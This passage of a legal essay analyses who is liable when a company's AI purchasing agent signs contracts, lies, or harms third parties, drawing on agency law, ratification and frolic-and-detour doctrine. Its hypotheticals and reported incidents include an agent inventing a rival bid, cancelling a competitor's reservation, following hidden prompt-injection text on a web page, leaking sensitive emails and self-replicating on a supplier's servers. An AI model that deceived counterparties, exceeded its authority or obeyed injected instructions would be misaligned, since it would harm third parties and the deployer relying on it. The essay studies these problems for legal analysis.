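The rule is optional because many of the issues already fall under countries' own laws on mistake, and the drafters worried about interfering with those laws. It is broader than the common-law rule in *Quoine*, since the mistake doesn't have to concern a term. It might not have changed the result in that case, though. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but nobody at B2C2 was watching, and article 8 doesn't specify whether a court should ask what a person watching would have realized. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on the parties' state of mind but left the matter to judges.

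The first condition could also become harder to satisfy as strange purchases by AI agents become more familiar. A supplier might argue that every deployer should expect an occasional absurd order. Courts could avoid that result by asking whether the deployer should have expected the kind of order in dispute, rather than errors in general.

There is no clear sign that any country has enacted the model law. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on September 1 has no column for it, but that doesn't prove there are no enactments. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a text that should make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL model laws. Companies can also set their own rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is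 a working draft of standard terms that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### Act A at two prices

Suppose first that $48,000 is an ordinary price for a year's stock. The contract then binds the wholesaler. The wholesaler's software sent the signed contract, so section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes it to the wholesaler. Under section 14, it doesn't matter that nobody there read it. The individual's right to undo an error doesn't apply, because no individual made one. The law of mistake doesn't help either, because the purchasing manager's dislike of long contracts is not a false belief about a fact, and the supplier had no reason to know of it.

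Now suppose the usual price for the same stock is $4,800. The AI agent reads the price of a ten-box pallet as the price of one box and offers $48,000, ten times the usual price. The order is under the $50,000 limit, so the agent can send it without approval. The supplier's sales manager compares it with the price list, sees that something is wrong and quickly accepts.

The signature is still the wholesaler's, but the wholesaler can probably avoid the contract because the supplier knew of the error. A court would have to treat the software's misreading as the wholesaler's mistake, which seems a small step if it already treats the software's signature as the wholesaler's. The wholesaler would have to return any stock it had received. Article 8 would probably lead to the same result. In Singapore, the supplier might argue, as in *Quoine*, that the wholesaler was mistaken only about how its software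 would behave. But the programs in *Quoine* worked as designed, while this one misread a price.

The case is harder if the supplier's own software accepted the order and the sales manager never saw it. The *Quoine* majority's approach would favor the supplier unless its programmers had anticipated such errors. An American court could more easily find that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, since its price list showed the usual price. A supplier should not be able to keep a windfall just because it chose not to have a person review orders.

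### Who has to prove what

If the contract is the wholesaler's own act, the supplier doesn't have to prove apparent authority. Instead, the wholesaler must prove a mistake and show that the supplier had reason to know of it, or find another ground for relief. The wholesaler is therefore more likely to have to pay if neither side has much evidence.

Contract law also handles strange acts better than the doctrine of actual authority does, because under the law of mistake, the strangeness of an act usually helps the deployer only if the other party could tell that the act was strange.

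The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leaves some room for arguments about authority, because section 9 keeps existing rules on attribution in place. A court that treated the AI agent as a legal agent could still ask whether it had authority to sign. The statute covers only transactions, and article 7 of the Model Law covers only contracts, so neither makes the wholesaler liable for the invented bid in Act B or the canceled reservation in Act C.

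## Ratification: accepting the act afterwards

If a court decided that the wholesaler's software had no authority to sign the one-year contract in Act A, the supplier could still argue that the wholesaler ratified the contract by accepting it afterwards. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal that approves an unauthorized act gives it the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. DeMott observes in *Ratification* that in the United States the third party is almost always the one relying on the doctrine, to hold the principal to an act it now disowns.

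Suppose the contract provides for twelve monthly deliveries worth $4,000 each, and the wholesaler sells the first month's goods. Whether that sale commits the wholesaler to the other eleven deliveries depends largely on what it knew at the time.

### What counts as approval

A principal can ratify an act by saying so, or through conduct that makes sense only if it consents. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) includes the Restatement's example of a used-car salesperson who defames a competitor on television, although the dealer had not authorized any public statements. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance. Keeping the proceeds of an unauthorized act can also ratify it, because someone who rejected a contract would normally return the goods.

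The approval has to concern a particular act. DeMott discusses *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled a client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission and absconded with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that recovering this money ratified the settlement. The court wanted more facts before accepting that argument, because nothing in the client's paperwork indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the lawyer's deal.

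Under American law, a principal can ratify a contract without telling anyone outside the business. If the purchasing manager writes to a colleague, "Fine, we'll keep the contract", that message could bind the wholesaler once the supplier gets hold of it. In Germany and South Africa, the principal must tell either the agent or the third party. It is unclear whether typing an approval into a chat with the software would be enough there.

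Ratifying a contract is different from consenting to a new one. If the wholesaler and the supplier negotiate a new contract in March, it binds them from March, on whatever terms they both accept. If the wholesaler instead ratifies in March a contract that its AI agent signed in January, the contract counts as binding from January, and the supplier doesn't have to agree again.

Failing to object is usually weaker evidence of consent. A wholesaler that learns of the contract and does nothing hasn't necessarily approved it, although past dealings may give the supplier good reason to interpret silence as approval. The supplier may also be able to rely on estoppel, which doesn't require consent. Under section 4.08, a principal that appears to have ratified the contract may be unable to deny having done so if the supplier reasonably relied on that appearance and lost out, for example by turning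 away another customer.

### All of the contract, and in time

Under section 4.07, a principal must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. The wholesaler can't keep January's cheap delivery and reject the other eleven. A principal that ratifies also takes responsibility for how its agent got the deal. If the wholesaler confirmed the contract in Act B after learning that its agent had got the discount by inventing the rival bid, it would be responsible for that lie.

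DeMott points out that the principal's power to ratify resembles a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves. If the price of the goods rises by a fifth before March, the wholesaler can ratify the contract and keep its fixed price for the year. If the price falls, it can deny that the software had authority. Section 4.05 limits this advantage. A ratification has no effect if the supplier has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the contract would be unfair.

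English law doesn't let the supplier withdraw while the deployer decides whether to ratify. German law lets the supplier demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. These rules could matter more with AI agents, because a deployer whose software signs many unauthorized contracts can choose which ones to ratify. The deployer also gives up less by ratifying. A principal that ratifies a human agent's act normally loses its claim against the agent for exceeding authority, but a deployer has no such claim against its software.

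### The first month's goods, with the log and without it

Suppose first that the purchasing manager reads in the AI agent's log that it has signed a one-year, non-cancellable contract, and then tells the warehouse to sell the goods. The wholesaler has probably ratified the contract, because the manager knew the terms, had the goods and could have rejected the deal. In *Russ v. Telfener* (1893), a federal circuit court in Texas held that a principal can't take back a deliberate ratification made with knowledge of the circumstances.

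Now suppose nobody opens the log, and the warehouse receives what looks like an ordinary delivery and sells it. Section 4.06 requires knowledge of the material facts, and the length of the contract is one of them. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal sold property that his agent had bought for him, and learned only afterwards that the agent had exceeded his authority. By then he could not return the property, and the Arkansas Supreme Court did not treat the sale as ratification.

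If the manager learns the truth from the log in February and the wholesaler then sells February's goods too, the second sale looks like approval of the whole contract. To avoid that, the manager should tell the supplier promptly and set the goods aside.

Section 2314 of the California Civil Code allows a principal to rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, gives a similar rule, but one that protects people who have relied on the ratification in good faith.

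### Choosing not to look

The knowledge requirement has an exception for a principal that ratifies knowing that it lacks the facts. Suppose the manager hears that the software "signed something" with the supplier and replies, "Whatever it signed, honor it." The manager has accepted the risk that the contract lasts a year. A general policy of accepting everything the AI agent does would probably be too vague to ratify a contract that nobody had identified.

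A court can also infer that a principal took this risk if the principal knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) includes two of the Restatement's examples. In one, a principal approves the purchase of a chandelier that it knows came from an old building, without inspecting it, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In the other, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of a new returns policy. The principal knows there is no such policy but approves the contract, and so takes the risk that its agent misled the customer.

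The second example is very close to Act B. If the supplier writes, "We are pleased to have matched your other bid", and the manager knows there was no other bid, the manager should find out what the software told the supplier before approving the deal. In Act A, an invoice marked "delivery 1 of 12" would be a similar warning.

It is less clear whether a deployer that never reads the logs has chosen to remain ignorant. Such a deployer knows, in a general way, that it doesn't know what its software is doing, but *Kristensen* suggests that this isn't enough. Click Media, a marketing company, had hired another firm to find potential borrowers under a contract that allowed the firm to advertise by text message. The firm sent texts that violated federal law. The Ninth Circuit held that Click Media had not ratified them, because knowing that an agent uses a common marketing method is not a reason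 to suspect that it is breaking the law.

In *Henderson*, the Ninth Circuit went further, holding that a jury could find that United Student Aid Funds had ratified debt collectors' unlawful calls, either because it actually knew of them or because it was willfully ignorant of them. United Student Aid Funds owned defaulted student loans and used a servicing company that hired the collectors. Audits by United Student Aid Funds in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found that collectors had called people on numbers they had not agreed to be called on. It recommended corrective action, but the servicer kept using the collectors and United Student Aid Funds kept accepting the payments.

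Judge Jay Bybee dissented. He thought the majority had effectively imposed strict liability, because the audits might have found nothing worse than wrong numbers, and asking the servicer to correct problems was the opposite of approving them. His objection would be much stronger against a rule that treated every unread log as willful ignorance, since no company reads everything its software records. An unread log should count against the wholesaler when something outside the log, such as the marked invoice, gave someone a reason to read it.

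### Logs as evidence of knowledge

The supplier can use circumstantial evidence to prove what the wholesaler knew, and software leaves a lot of it. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, by the law firm Venable, warns that prompts, logs and audit trails may later support a claim that a company deliberately disregarded known risks. It is about patents, but a supplier could use the same kinds of record to argue ratification.

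The activity log records what the software did, but the supplier also needs evidence that the information reached the manager, such as an alert, a reply or a record of who opened the file. Even proof that the manager opened the log shows fairly little about what the manager knew if the log runs to 900 pages and the one-year term appears on page 612. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work well for AI agents that operate at great speed and scale, so courts should be careful about treating access to information as knowledge of it.

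A short summary may be better evidence than the full log. Suppose a daily report reads "Supply contract signed, $48,000", and the manager who receives it doesn't know that the contract lasts a year. If a normal order is $4,000, the figure is still a good reason to ask. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that guidance from federal cybersecurity and national security agencies signals that companies will have to monitor and explain what their agents do. That could make courts more willing to find that a reasonable manager would have investigated, although a duty to monitor doesn't amount to consent to whatever the monitoring would have found.

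### Imputed knowledge

Under section 5.03, agency law treats a principal as having notice of facts that its agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott 2003) gives the example of Bernard, who sells a painting for a collector named Isabella. Bernard tells the buyer it is a Vermeer, although he knows it is a nineteenth-century forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to her, so the buyer can sue her for fraud.

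DeMott justifies the rule partly by agents' reluctance to pass on news their principals won't want to hear. An AI agent doesn't have that reluctance, but its deployer can limit what it reports. The wholesaler, for example, could set its software to send only a daily total. Imputation would stop the wholesaler from benefiting from that choice, so the justification applies fairly well to AI agents, even though the deployer rather than the agent would be responsible for the limited reporting.

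This is the rule behind DeMott's warning about attributing to deployers what their software "knows". Section 5.03 covers only facts material to the agent's duties, so Mik overstates the rule in saying that a principal could be deemed to know everything its AI agent knows. If the wholesaler's software has access to the company mailbox, an email about a supplier's late deliveries would count, but one about an employee's medical leave would not. But the limit protects a principal less when the buyer is software than when it is human, because a court might decide that the software had "reason to know" anything it could have worked out by searching the whole mailbox.

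In Act B, imputation would help the supplier prove the hardest part of a fraud claim, that the wholesaler knew the rival bid was invented. If the software's records showed that it had received no such bid, a court could treat the software as knowing that its statement was false and impute that knowledge to the wholesaler. DeMott accepts that imputation could "simplify litigation" over opaque systems.

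Mik doubts that the doctrine can be transferred this way. It developed for knowledge in human brains, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical values set during training. That knowledge is difficult to extract, and it is debatable whether software can "know" anything. The difficulty of extraction is a strong objection to imputing what a model absorbed in training, because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, which leaves a court no stable fact to impute. The objection is much weaker for a price list that the software opened during the negotiation and quoted in its log.

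*The Phantom Agent* argues that the law can attach consequences to artificial agency without making software a person. A court that agreed could impute the contents of the agent's log to the principal and ignore the model's weights. Legislatures can also bar imputation. Under *Imputed knowledge and notice*, a real estate brokerage provision in the Revised Code of Washington, a principal doesn't have notice of facts that only its agent knows, unless the two agree otherwise in writing.

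Imputed knowledge can't sensibly satisfy ratification's knowledge requirement, because the agent would then supply both the unauthorized act and the knowledge needed to approve it. The wholesaler's software had a record of the contract's length when it signed. If that counted as the wholesaler's knowledge, selling the first month's goods would ratify the contract even if no one had opened the log. Under that rule, *Martin v. Hickman* would presumably have come out the other way, since the agent must have known what he had bought.

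For ratification, the knowledge should therefore belong to a person who could have accepted or rejected the contract for the wholesaler. Suppose the wholesaler uses a second AI agent to review the first one's log, and it flags the one-year term. If the flag stays in a folder that nobody opens, nobody has chosen whether to accept the contract. But a manager who receives it by email under the heading "Unusual contract term" has a reason to investigate, and may take the risk of ignorance by selling the goods without investigating.

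### Whether there is anything to ratify

To ratify is to approve an act that somebody else did. Section 4.03 requires that the other person "acted or purported to act as an agent", and four of the five defendants in *Kristensen* won because the firm that sent the texts had never heard of them. On the instrument view, the wholesaler's software isn't another person, so there may be nothing for the wholesaler to ratify.

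An AI agent can write that it is buying on the wholesaler's behalf, which looks like purporting to act as an agent. The Ninth Circuit amended its *Henderson* opinion in May 2019 to distinguish *Batzel v. Smith*, the case about the website's sponsor, as a decision under California law. The amended opinion kept the principle that ratification can create an agency relationship with someone "who is not an agent but pretends to be". But that person must be capable of becoming an agent, and a program is not a person, so the wholesaler can't make it an agent by approving the purchase.

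The objection makes little practical difference to contracts, because on the instrument view the contract in Act A is already the wholesaler's own and the supplier doesn't need ratification. Even if a court refused to treat the signature as the wholesaler's, the wholesaler could adopt the contract by its own conduct. The supplier sent the goods on written terms, and if a manager read those terms and then sold the goods, a court would have good grounds to find that the wholesaler had accepted the terms, whatever the legal status of the software that negotiated them.

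Courts sometimes use "adoption" to mean ratification. A California decision quoted in *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a model jury instruction with notes, defines ratification as the "subsequent adoption" of what another person did while ostensibly acting as an agent. Acceptance by conduct doesn't require another person to have acted as an agent, but it takes effect only when the manager accepts, so the contract would not be binding from the day the software signed.

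If the wholesaler sold the first month's goods without knowing about the contract, it hasn't adopted the terms either. The supplier could still claim restitution, which requires people to give up benefits they have no right to keep. The wholesaler would owe a reasonable price for the goods it sold, probably about $4,000, but would not have to take the other eleven deliveries. That seems fair if nobody at the wholesaler had reason to suspect a longer commitment.

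These substitutes work less well for torts. Ratification can make a principal liable for a human agent's tort, and even for punitive damages, but if software can't commit a tort, the principal has no tort to ratify. The supplier in Act B might recover the discount through restitution, because the wholesaler gained roughly what the supplier lost. But if the wholesaler gained only $2,000 from the cancellation in Act C, restitution would leave most of the other buyer's $30,000 loss uncompensated.

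### Continuing to run the AI agent

Suppose the manager learns about the canceled reservation on Monday and leaves the software running on Tuesday. The buyer in Act C might argue that the wholesaler has approved the cancellation. *Henderson* offers some support, because United Student Aid Funds kept taking payments from collectors whose methods it had criticized in its audits. The majority contrasted this with the response of the manufacturers in *Hodgin v. UTC* (2018), who investigated complaints about their retailers' telemarketing and ended their agreements with the offenders.

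But some of the money in *Henderson* came in through the calls themselves. The wholesaler might keep its software because it usually buys well, even while entirely regretting the cancellation. An employer that keeps a driver on after a crash hasn't approved the crash. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the relevant acts with full knowledge. It is hard to infer such a decision from a failure to switch the software off.

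*Henderson* also relied on what the debt collectors would have understood from the principal's silence. If nobody complains, a human agent may well conclude that the principal approves. Software without any memory of earlier tasks can't make that inference, but an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks may record that canceling a reservation worked and do it again.

Continuing to run the software therefore seems to matter more for later acts than for the past one. It shows that the wholesaler had notice of the problem, which could support a negligent supervision claim if the software cancels another reservation. It may also widen the software's authority if a court applies agency law. Under a comment to section 2.02, a principal's acquiescence in similar past acts is relevant to what the agent could reasonably believe. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user who repeatedly lets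 an AI agent perform a kind of task without intervening may give it implied authority to continue.

The wholesaler's response to the cancellation itself is better evidence of ratification. If the cancellation freed a delivery slot and the manager knowingly uses it, the wholesaler has accepted the benefit of that act. If the manager gives the slot back, apologizes to the other buyer and removes the software's ability to cancel reservations, the wholesaler has rejected the act, even if the software keeps buying stock that same afternoon.

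## Frolic and detour: when an agent leaves the job

The buyer in Act C never dealt with the wholesaler, so it can't claim that appearances misled it, and the wholesaler never approved the cancellation. If a human employee had canceled the reservation, the buyer would probably rely on the vicarious liability of employers (*respondeat superior*). The wholesaler would usually answer that the employee was acting outside the scope of employment, and it might want to say the same about its AI agent.

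### Detours, frolics and motives

The English judge Baron Parke gave the frolic defense its name in 1834, in a case where a servant's careless driving had injured a man. According to Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)*, Parke said a master was liable for a servant on the master's business, even one "going out of his way, against his master's implied commands", but not for a servant "going on a frolic of his own". This servant had only made a detour, so the master had to pay.

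Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement states the modern American rule. The scope of employment covers an employee's assigned work and anything else the employee does under the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope if it belongs to an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer", so an employee who means to serve the employer even in part usually stays within it. Lawyers call this the motive test or the purpose test because it depends so much on what the employee was trying to do. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, finds that it is the majority rule in the United States by a wide margin.

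Under a comment to section 7.07, employees don't leave the scope of employment merely because they are careless, make a mistake or disregard instructions. Geistfeld quotes Daniel Harris's explanation that if disobedience were enough, companies could order everyone to behave lawfully and then call every lapse unauthorized. A system prompt instruction never to lie to suppliers would therefore do little to protect the wholesaler in Act B from liability.

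The Restatement's examples show how quickly an employee can leave the job. A junior manager who handles complaints at a fast-food restaurant slams a fist into a stack of trays while arguing with a customer, and a tray injures the customer. The restaurant is liable for that injury, but it would not be liable if the manager followed the customer into the parking lot and attacked them over a personal accusation.

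In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024), the Maine Supreme Judicial Court applied section 7.07 to a McDonald's worker who shouted a racial slur at two customers in the parking lot after he had served them. The court held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable under the state's discrimination law, because some conduct is so extreme that no employee could reasonably have meant it to serve the employer. It also considered that the owner trained staff not to discriminate and fired the worker within a week.

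Arizona's version of the rule also depends on control. In *Engler v Gulf Interstate* (2012), a case about an employee's careless driving on a work trip, the Arizona Supreme Court held that conduct is outside the scope of employment when it doesn't further the employer's purposes and is beyond the employer's right of control. A deployer would find the second condition hard to meet because it has so much control over its software.

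### Foreseeable risk and close connection

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken seaman turned valves on the wall of a drydock, and the flooding damaged a ship. He was obviously not trying to help his employer, the United States. Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the government liable anyway. Friendly, whom Geistfeld quotes, thought that a business can't justly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities".

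Foreseeability is broader here than in an ordinary negligence case, where a court considers whether a careful person would have foreseen a particular danger and guarded against it. Friendly's test covers harm that an activity is likely to produce in the long run despite all reasonable precautions, much as workers' compensation covers injuries that arise from a job. California had already moved this way in *Carr v. William C. Crowell Company* (1946), in which a construction worker threw a hammer at someone after an argument on the site. Justice Roger Traynor found it enough that the dispute arose out of the employment. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), a case about the sexual abuse of children at a treatment facility.

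Most American courts have rejected the foreseeable-risk test because it seems to have no natural limit. Geistfeld cites Gary Schwartz's objection that cuts are characteristic of selling knives, yet knife sellers are not automatically liable for them. Geistfeld would keep the idea but hold employers liable for torts that employees commit for purely personal reasons only if the job foreseeably raised the risk of such misconduct above its level outside work.

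English judges instead consider how closely the wrong was connected with the job. In the House of Lords case *Lister and Others v Hesley Hall Ltd* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care. According to Legal Action Group's summary, *Lister v Hesley Hall Ltd*, the judges held that the abuse was so closely connected with the warden's employment that it was fair and just to hold the employer liable. The warden was plainly not serving the school, so a strict purpose test would have weighed against liability.

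The UK Supreme Court made the English test harder to satisfy in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). The supermarket chain Morrisons told Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grudge against it, to send its payroll data to its external auditors. He did so, but kept a copy and later put it on a public website. The lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, partly because of a remark in an earlier judgment that an employee's motive was irrelevant. The Supreme Court said they had taken this remark out of context, and that it mattered a great deal whether Skelton was doing his employer's business or pursuing a vendetta.

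Under *Morrison*, a court first identifies the "field of activities" that the employer entrusted to the employee. It then considers whether the wrong was so closely connected with authorized acts that one can fairly treat it as done in the ordinary course of the job. Publishing the data was not part of Skelton's field of activities, and it was not enough that his job gave him the opportunity to do it.

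*Misunderstandings about Vicarious Liability* (2020), by the barristers' chambers 7BR, calls the decision a "potential narrowing" of the law. It might now cast doubt on results like the one in the older case *Brink's Global Services Inc & Ors v Igrox Ltd & Anor*. A worker stole 15 bars of silver from a shipping container that his employer had sent him to fumigate, and the trial judge applied *Lister* to hold the employer liable. Like Skelton, the worker used access that came with an assigned task for his own ends. One can still distinguish the cases, because the worker stole from the container he was supposed to be treating, whereas Skelton had finished his task before he published anything.

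### Authorized torts and independent contractors

Section 7.07 applies only to employees, but section 7.04 applies to any agent acting with actual authority. The principal is liable if the agent's conduct is a tort, or if it would have been a tort had the principal done it. The second alternative is useful for thinking about software because it doesn't require an agent that can commit a tort. If the wholesaler's prompt had read "invent a rival bid if that gets the price down", the supplier in Act B could point out that the wholesaler would have committed fraud if it had written the software's message itself. The supplier might not need the analogy with agency, since the wholesaler would have been using the software to lie.

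The wholesaler gave no such instruction. A general order to buy at the lowest cost doesn't authorize fraud or interference with other buyers, so section 7.04 probably doesn't cover Acts B and C. The claimants would have to argue that the software was like an employee acting within the scope of employment.

Anyone applying frolic and detour to an AI agent would first have to show that the agent is more like an employee than an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor normally isn't vicariously liable for the contractor's torts, because the contractor decides how to do the work. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that people who give AI agents a goal are often in the same position, because they leave the means to the software.

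Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks a user who makes a general request for access should not be liable for a commitment like that. The developer or deployer that left the software free to make it may be liable instead.

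The comparison with contractors is somewhat plausible for a consumer who typed one sentence into somebody else's product, but less so for the wholesaler. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends on the hirer's *right* to control how the work is done, even if the hirer never uses it. Geistfeld notes that the power to end the relationship isn't enough, since a client can also dismiss a contractor. The wholesaler's ability to switch the agent off therefore proves little, but the wholesaler can also rewrite the prompt, remove tools and require approval for each message, which are controls over how the software works.

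Unlike software, a contractor is also someone other than the client whom the victim can sue. Heyneman's dispute was about a contract, and a contractor who is also an agent can bind the client to one, so the rule on contractors' torts doesn't settle whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money.

### Whether software can have a frolic

Suppose a court is willing to treat the wholesaler's AI agent as an employee, and to treat its conduct as a tort if the same conduct by a human would be one. The wholesaler then argues that the software was on a frolic. The central argument against that defense goes as follows:

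1. An employee goes on a frolic only by pursuing a purpose of the employee's own.
2. An AI agent has no purpose of its own that the law recognizes.
3. An AI agent therefore can't go on a frolic.
4. When it does harm in pursuit of its assigned goal, it stays within the scope of employment, and its deployer is liable.

If this is right, companies would have less protection from liability for their software than for their staff.

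The first premise is close to section 7.07, but the section is broader. It excludes independent conduct "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose" of the employer, whether or not that conduct serves a private purpose. A deployer could object that if software has no purposes, it never intends to serve its deployer, and perhaps everything it does falls outside the scope of employment.

A court could avoid that odd result in two ways. It could infer a helpful purpose from the software's outward behavior, as Ayres and Balkin's idea of ascribed intentions would allow. But it would then be awkward for the court to refuse to infer a harmful purpose, which would cast doubt on the second premise. The better way is to rely on section 7.07, which covers assigned work without requiring proof of any particular intention. Its exclusion applies only to an *independent* course of conduct, so a deployer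 would have to show that the software had stopped doing its assigned work.

In England, the first premise is weaker. Under *Morrison*, an act can fall outside an employee's field of activities for reasons other than the employee's private purposes, so an AI agent might leave the job even if it has no private purposes.

The best support for the second premise is the reason for excluding frolics. According to a comment to section 7.07 that the Maine Supreme Judicial Court quotes, intentional misconduct that is distinct from the assigned work may have no more to do with the job than with the rest of the employee's life. Someone with a violent temper might attack a customer, a neighbor or another driver. The wholesaler's software has no life outside the job, and it was on the portal only because the wholesaler put it to work and gave it the logins. So even if it has something that can be called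 a private purpose, there is less reason to treat the resulting harm as unconnected with the business.

### The argument applied to four cases

Act B is the easiest case. The AI agent was supposed to keep costs down, and it invented a rival bid to get a lower price. Overzealous human buyers do this too, and their employers are liable because the lie was meant to help the business. Nothing suggests that the software was pursuing any goal other than the wholesaler's.

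In Act C, the outcome could depend on why the software canceled the reservation. If it did so to free stock for the wholesaler, the analysis is the same as in Act B. If the log shows no reason, the nearest human comparison is a clerk who clicks on the wrong line of a booking screen, and mistakes in assigned work stay within the scope of employment. Extreme conduct is useful evidence about a human because it suggests a private motive, such as anger, but in software it may suggest only a malfunction. The wholesaler might therefore struggle to argue that the cancellation, like the slur in Maine, was too extreme to be part of the job.

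The third case is an AI agent that an outsider has misled. Imagine a supplier's product page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to cancel any competing reservations, and the wholesaler's software follows them. The right comparison seems to be a human employee who falls for a forged email from the boss. That employee is still doing the job, though perhaps carelessly. Cheong and colleagues explain that an AI agent processes all the text it receives through the same reasoning, so it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

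Some of their examples fit the comparison less well. One AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner described a request as urgent. Others followed instructions that an outsider could add to a shared document, then attacked other agents and removed users. Another recognized that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request but went ahead without doing so. These agents may have had no purpose of their own, but they weren't pursuing the assigned goal either, so the fourth step of the argument doesn't apply. A deployer could compare them to an employee who has taken a bribe. That seems wrong insofar as the software, unlike the employee, gains nothing, but section 7.07 doesn't mention gain, and a court could decide either way.

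The position is different if the outsider steals a password and operates the wholesaler's account directly. That is more like stealing a company van, and the wholesaler's liability would depend on whether it had been careless with the password.

The hardest case for the second premise is a model that learned the wrong goal in training. Say the developer rewarded the model for each completed order, and it learned to seek completed orders for their own sake. At the wholesaler, it cancels the other buyer's reservation to complete an order for goods the wholesaler no longer needs. The model resembles a salesperson who pads the figures to earn a bonus. But completing orders is still the assigned work, so a court could find that the model was serving the wholesaler at least in part.

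A more extreme case would be harder to treat as part of the job. If the software used its login to run extra copies of itself on a supplier's servers, and did so whichever company it worked for, most people would say that it had a purpose of its own. The law could still decline to recognize that purpose as a choice about liability, without settling whether the software had one. A good reason for that choice is that the victim of a frolic can sue a human employee but can't sue the software.

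### Attempts to repair the analogy

Anat Lior was among the scholars who proposed applying *respondeat superior* to AI. As Cheong and colleagues describe these proposals, a company that provides an AI agent would be liable only for the agent's conduct within its scope, just as an employer isn't liable for everything its staff do. Supporters favor this approach particularly for harms that nobody could foresee. In later work, which Yao discusses, Lior argues that courts can describe foreseeability broadly because, although nobody may be able to predict a particular failure to follow a user's wishes, everyone knows that such failures happen. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose some duty of care, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide fault among several companies.

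Diamantis (2023) proposes in *Employed Algorithms* that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee for purposes of liability if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. Courts could then borrow the rules for employees without deciding whether software is a person. The wholesaler would fairly clearly be the employer, since it writes the instructions and keeps the savings. But courts would still have to decide how far the scope of employment extends in order to answer the frolic defense.

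Yao thinks that software can go on a "computational frolic", and calls the category "autonomous drift". A court would look for it in the interaction log, a timestamped record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and approvals. Yao proposes four questions about the harmful step:

- Does the log show a goal that a human set?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step in ordinary means-end terms?
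- Was the step within the software's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Was it high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party, and did the software take it without asking for confirmation?

The second question decides how most cases are classified. If the software chose an unauthorized way to reach the user's goal, Yao applies the rules on contractors. If its conduct has no connection to the user's goal, or it has adopted a new ultimate aim, it has drifted. The user's liability then "detaches entirely", and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao's clearest example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm without being told to. A mixed example is a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the agent's contribution was rejected. Its operator had authorized it to blog about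 its work, so Yao would classify the delegation, the writing of the attack and its publication separately.

Acts B and C would probably not count as drift under these questions, as long as the log connects the cancellation to buying stock. The wholesaler could still try Yao's contractor argument, though that argument fits the wholesaler poorly.

Dividing an incident into steps is better than asking whether an AI agent was "autonomous" in general. Employees also move in and out of the scope of employment during a single afternoon. Relying on stated subgoals is less convincing, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to the act. A model that writes "this will help us obtain stock" before every step would rarely appear to drift, whatever actually caused its actions. Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences from missing or selective logs. This addresses deployers that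 hide records, but not complete logs of misleading explanations.

Yao's rule also releases users from liability when the software behaves most strangely. A victim might then have only a product claim against the developer, even if the user gave the software its logins. In California, a deployer that relied on the rule would have to overcome a statute that bars the autonomous operation of an AI system as a standalone defense.

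Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy because, they argue, AI agents do not get drunk or tired or act for personal reasons. Courts look partly for such human failings and motives when deciding whether an employee was within the scope of employment. Cheong and colleagues are right that courts would lose the usual signs of a frolic. But the main rule can apply without the exception, which could equally make deployers liable for everything their software does at work that would be a tort if a human did it. Cheong and colleagues themselves endorse the idea behind *respondeat superior*, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

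### The same facts under two tests

The purpose test and the foreseeable-risk test often give the same result, but an AI agent's conduct can pass either one and fail the other. The table assumes that a court would treat the software as an employee.

| What happened | Purpose test (section 7.07) | Foreseeable-risk test (*Bushey*) |
|---|---|---|
| It invents a rival bid to get a discount (Act B) | Within scope | Within scope |
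| It cancels a reservation to obtain stock (Act C) | Within scope | Probably within scope |
| Hidden text on a web page leads it to attack another company | Open to dispute | Probably within scope |
| It pursues a goal from training that is useless to the wholesaler | Outside scope, if the court recognizes the goal as its own | Probably within scope |
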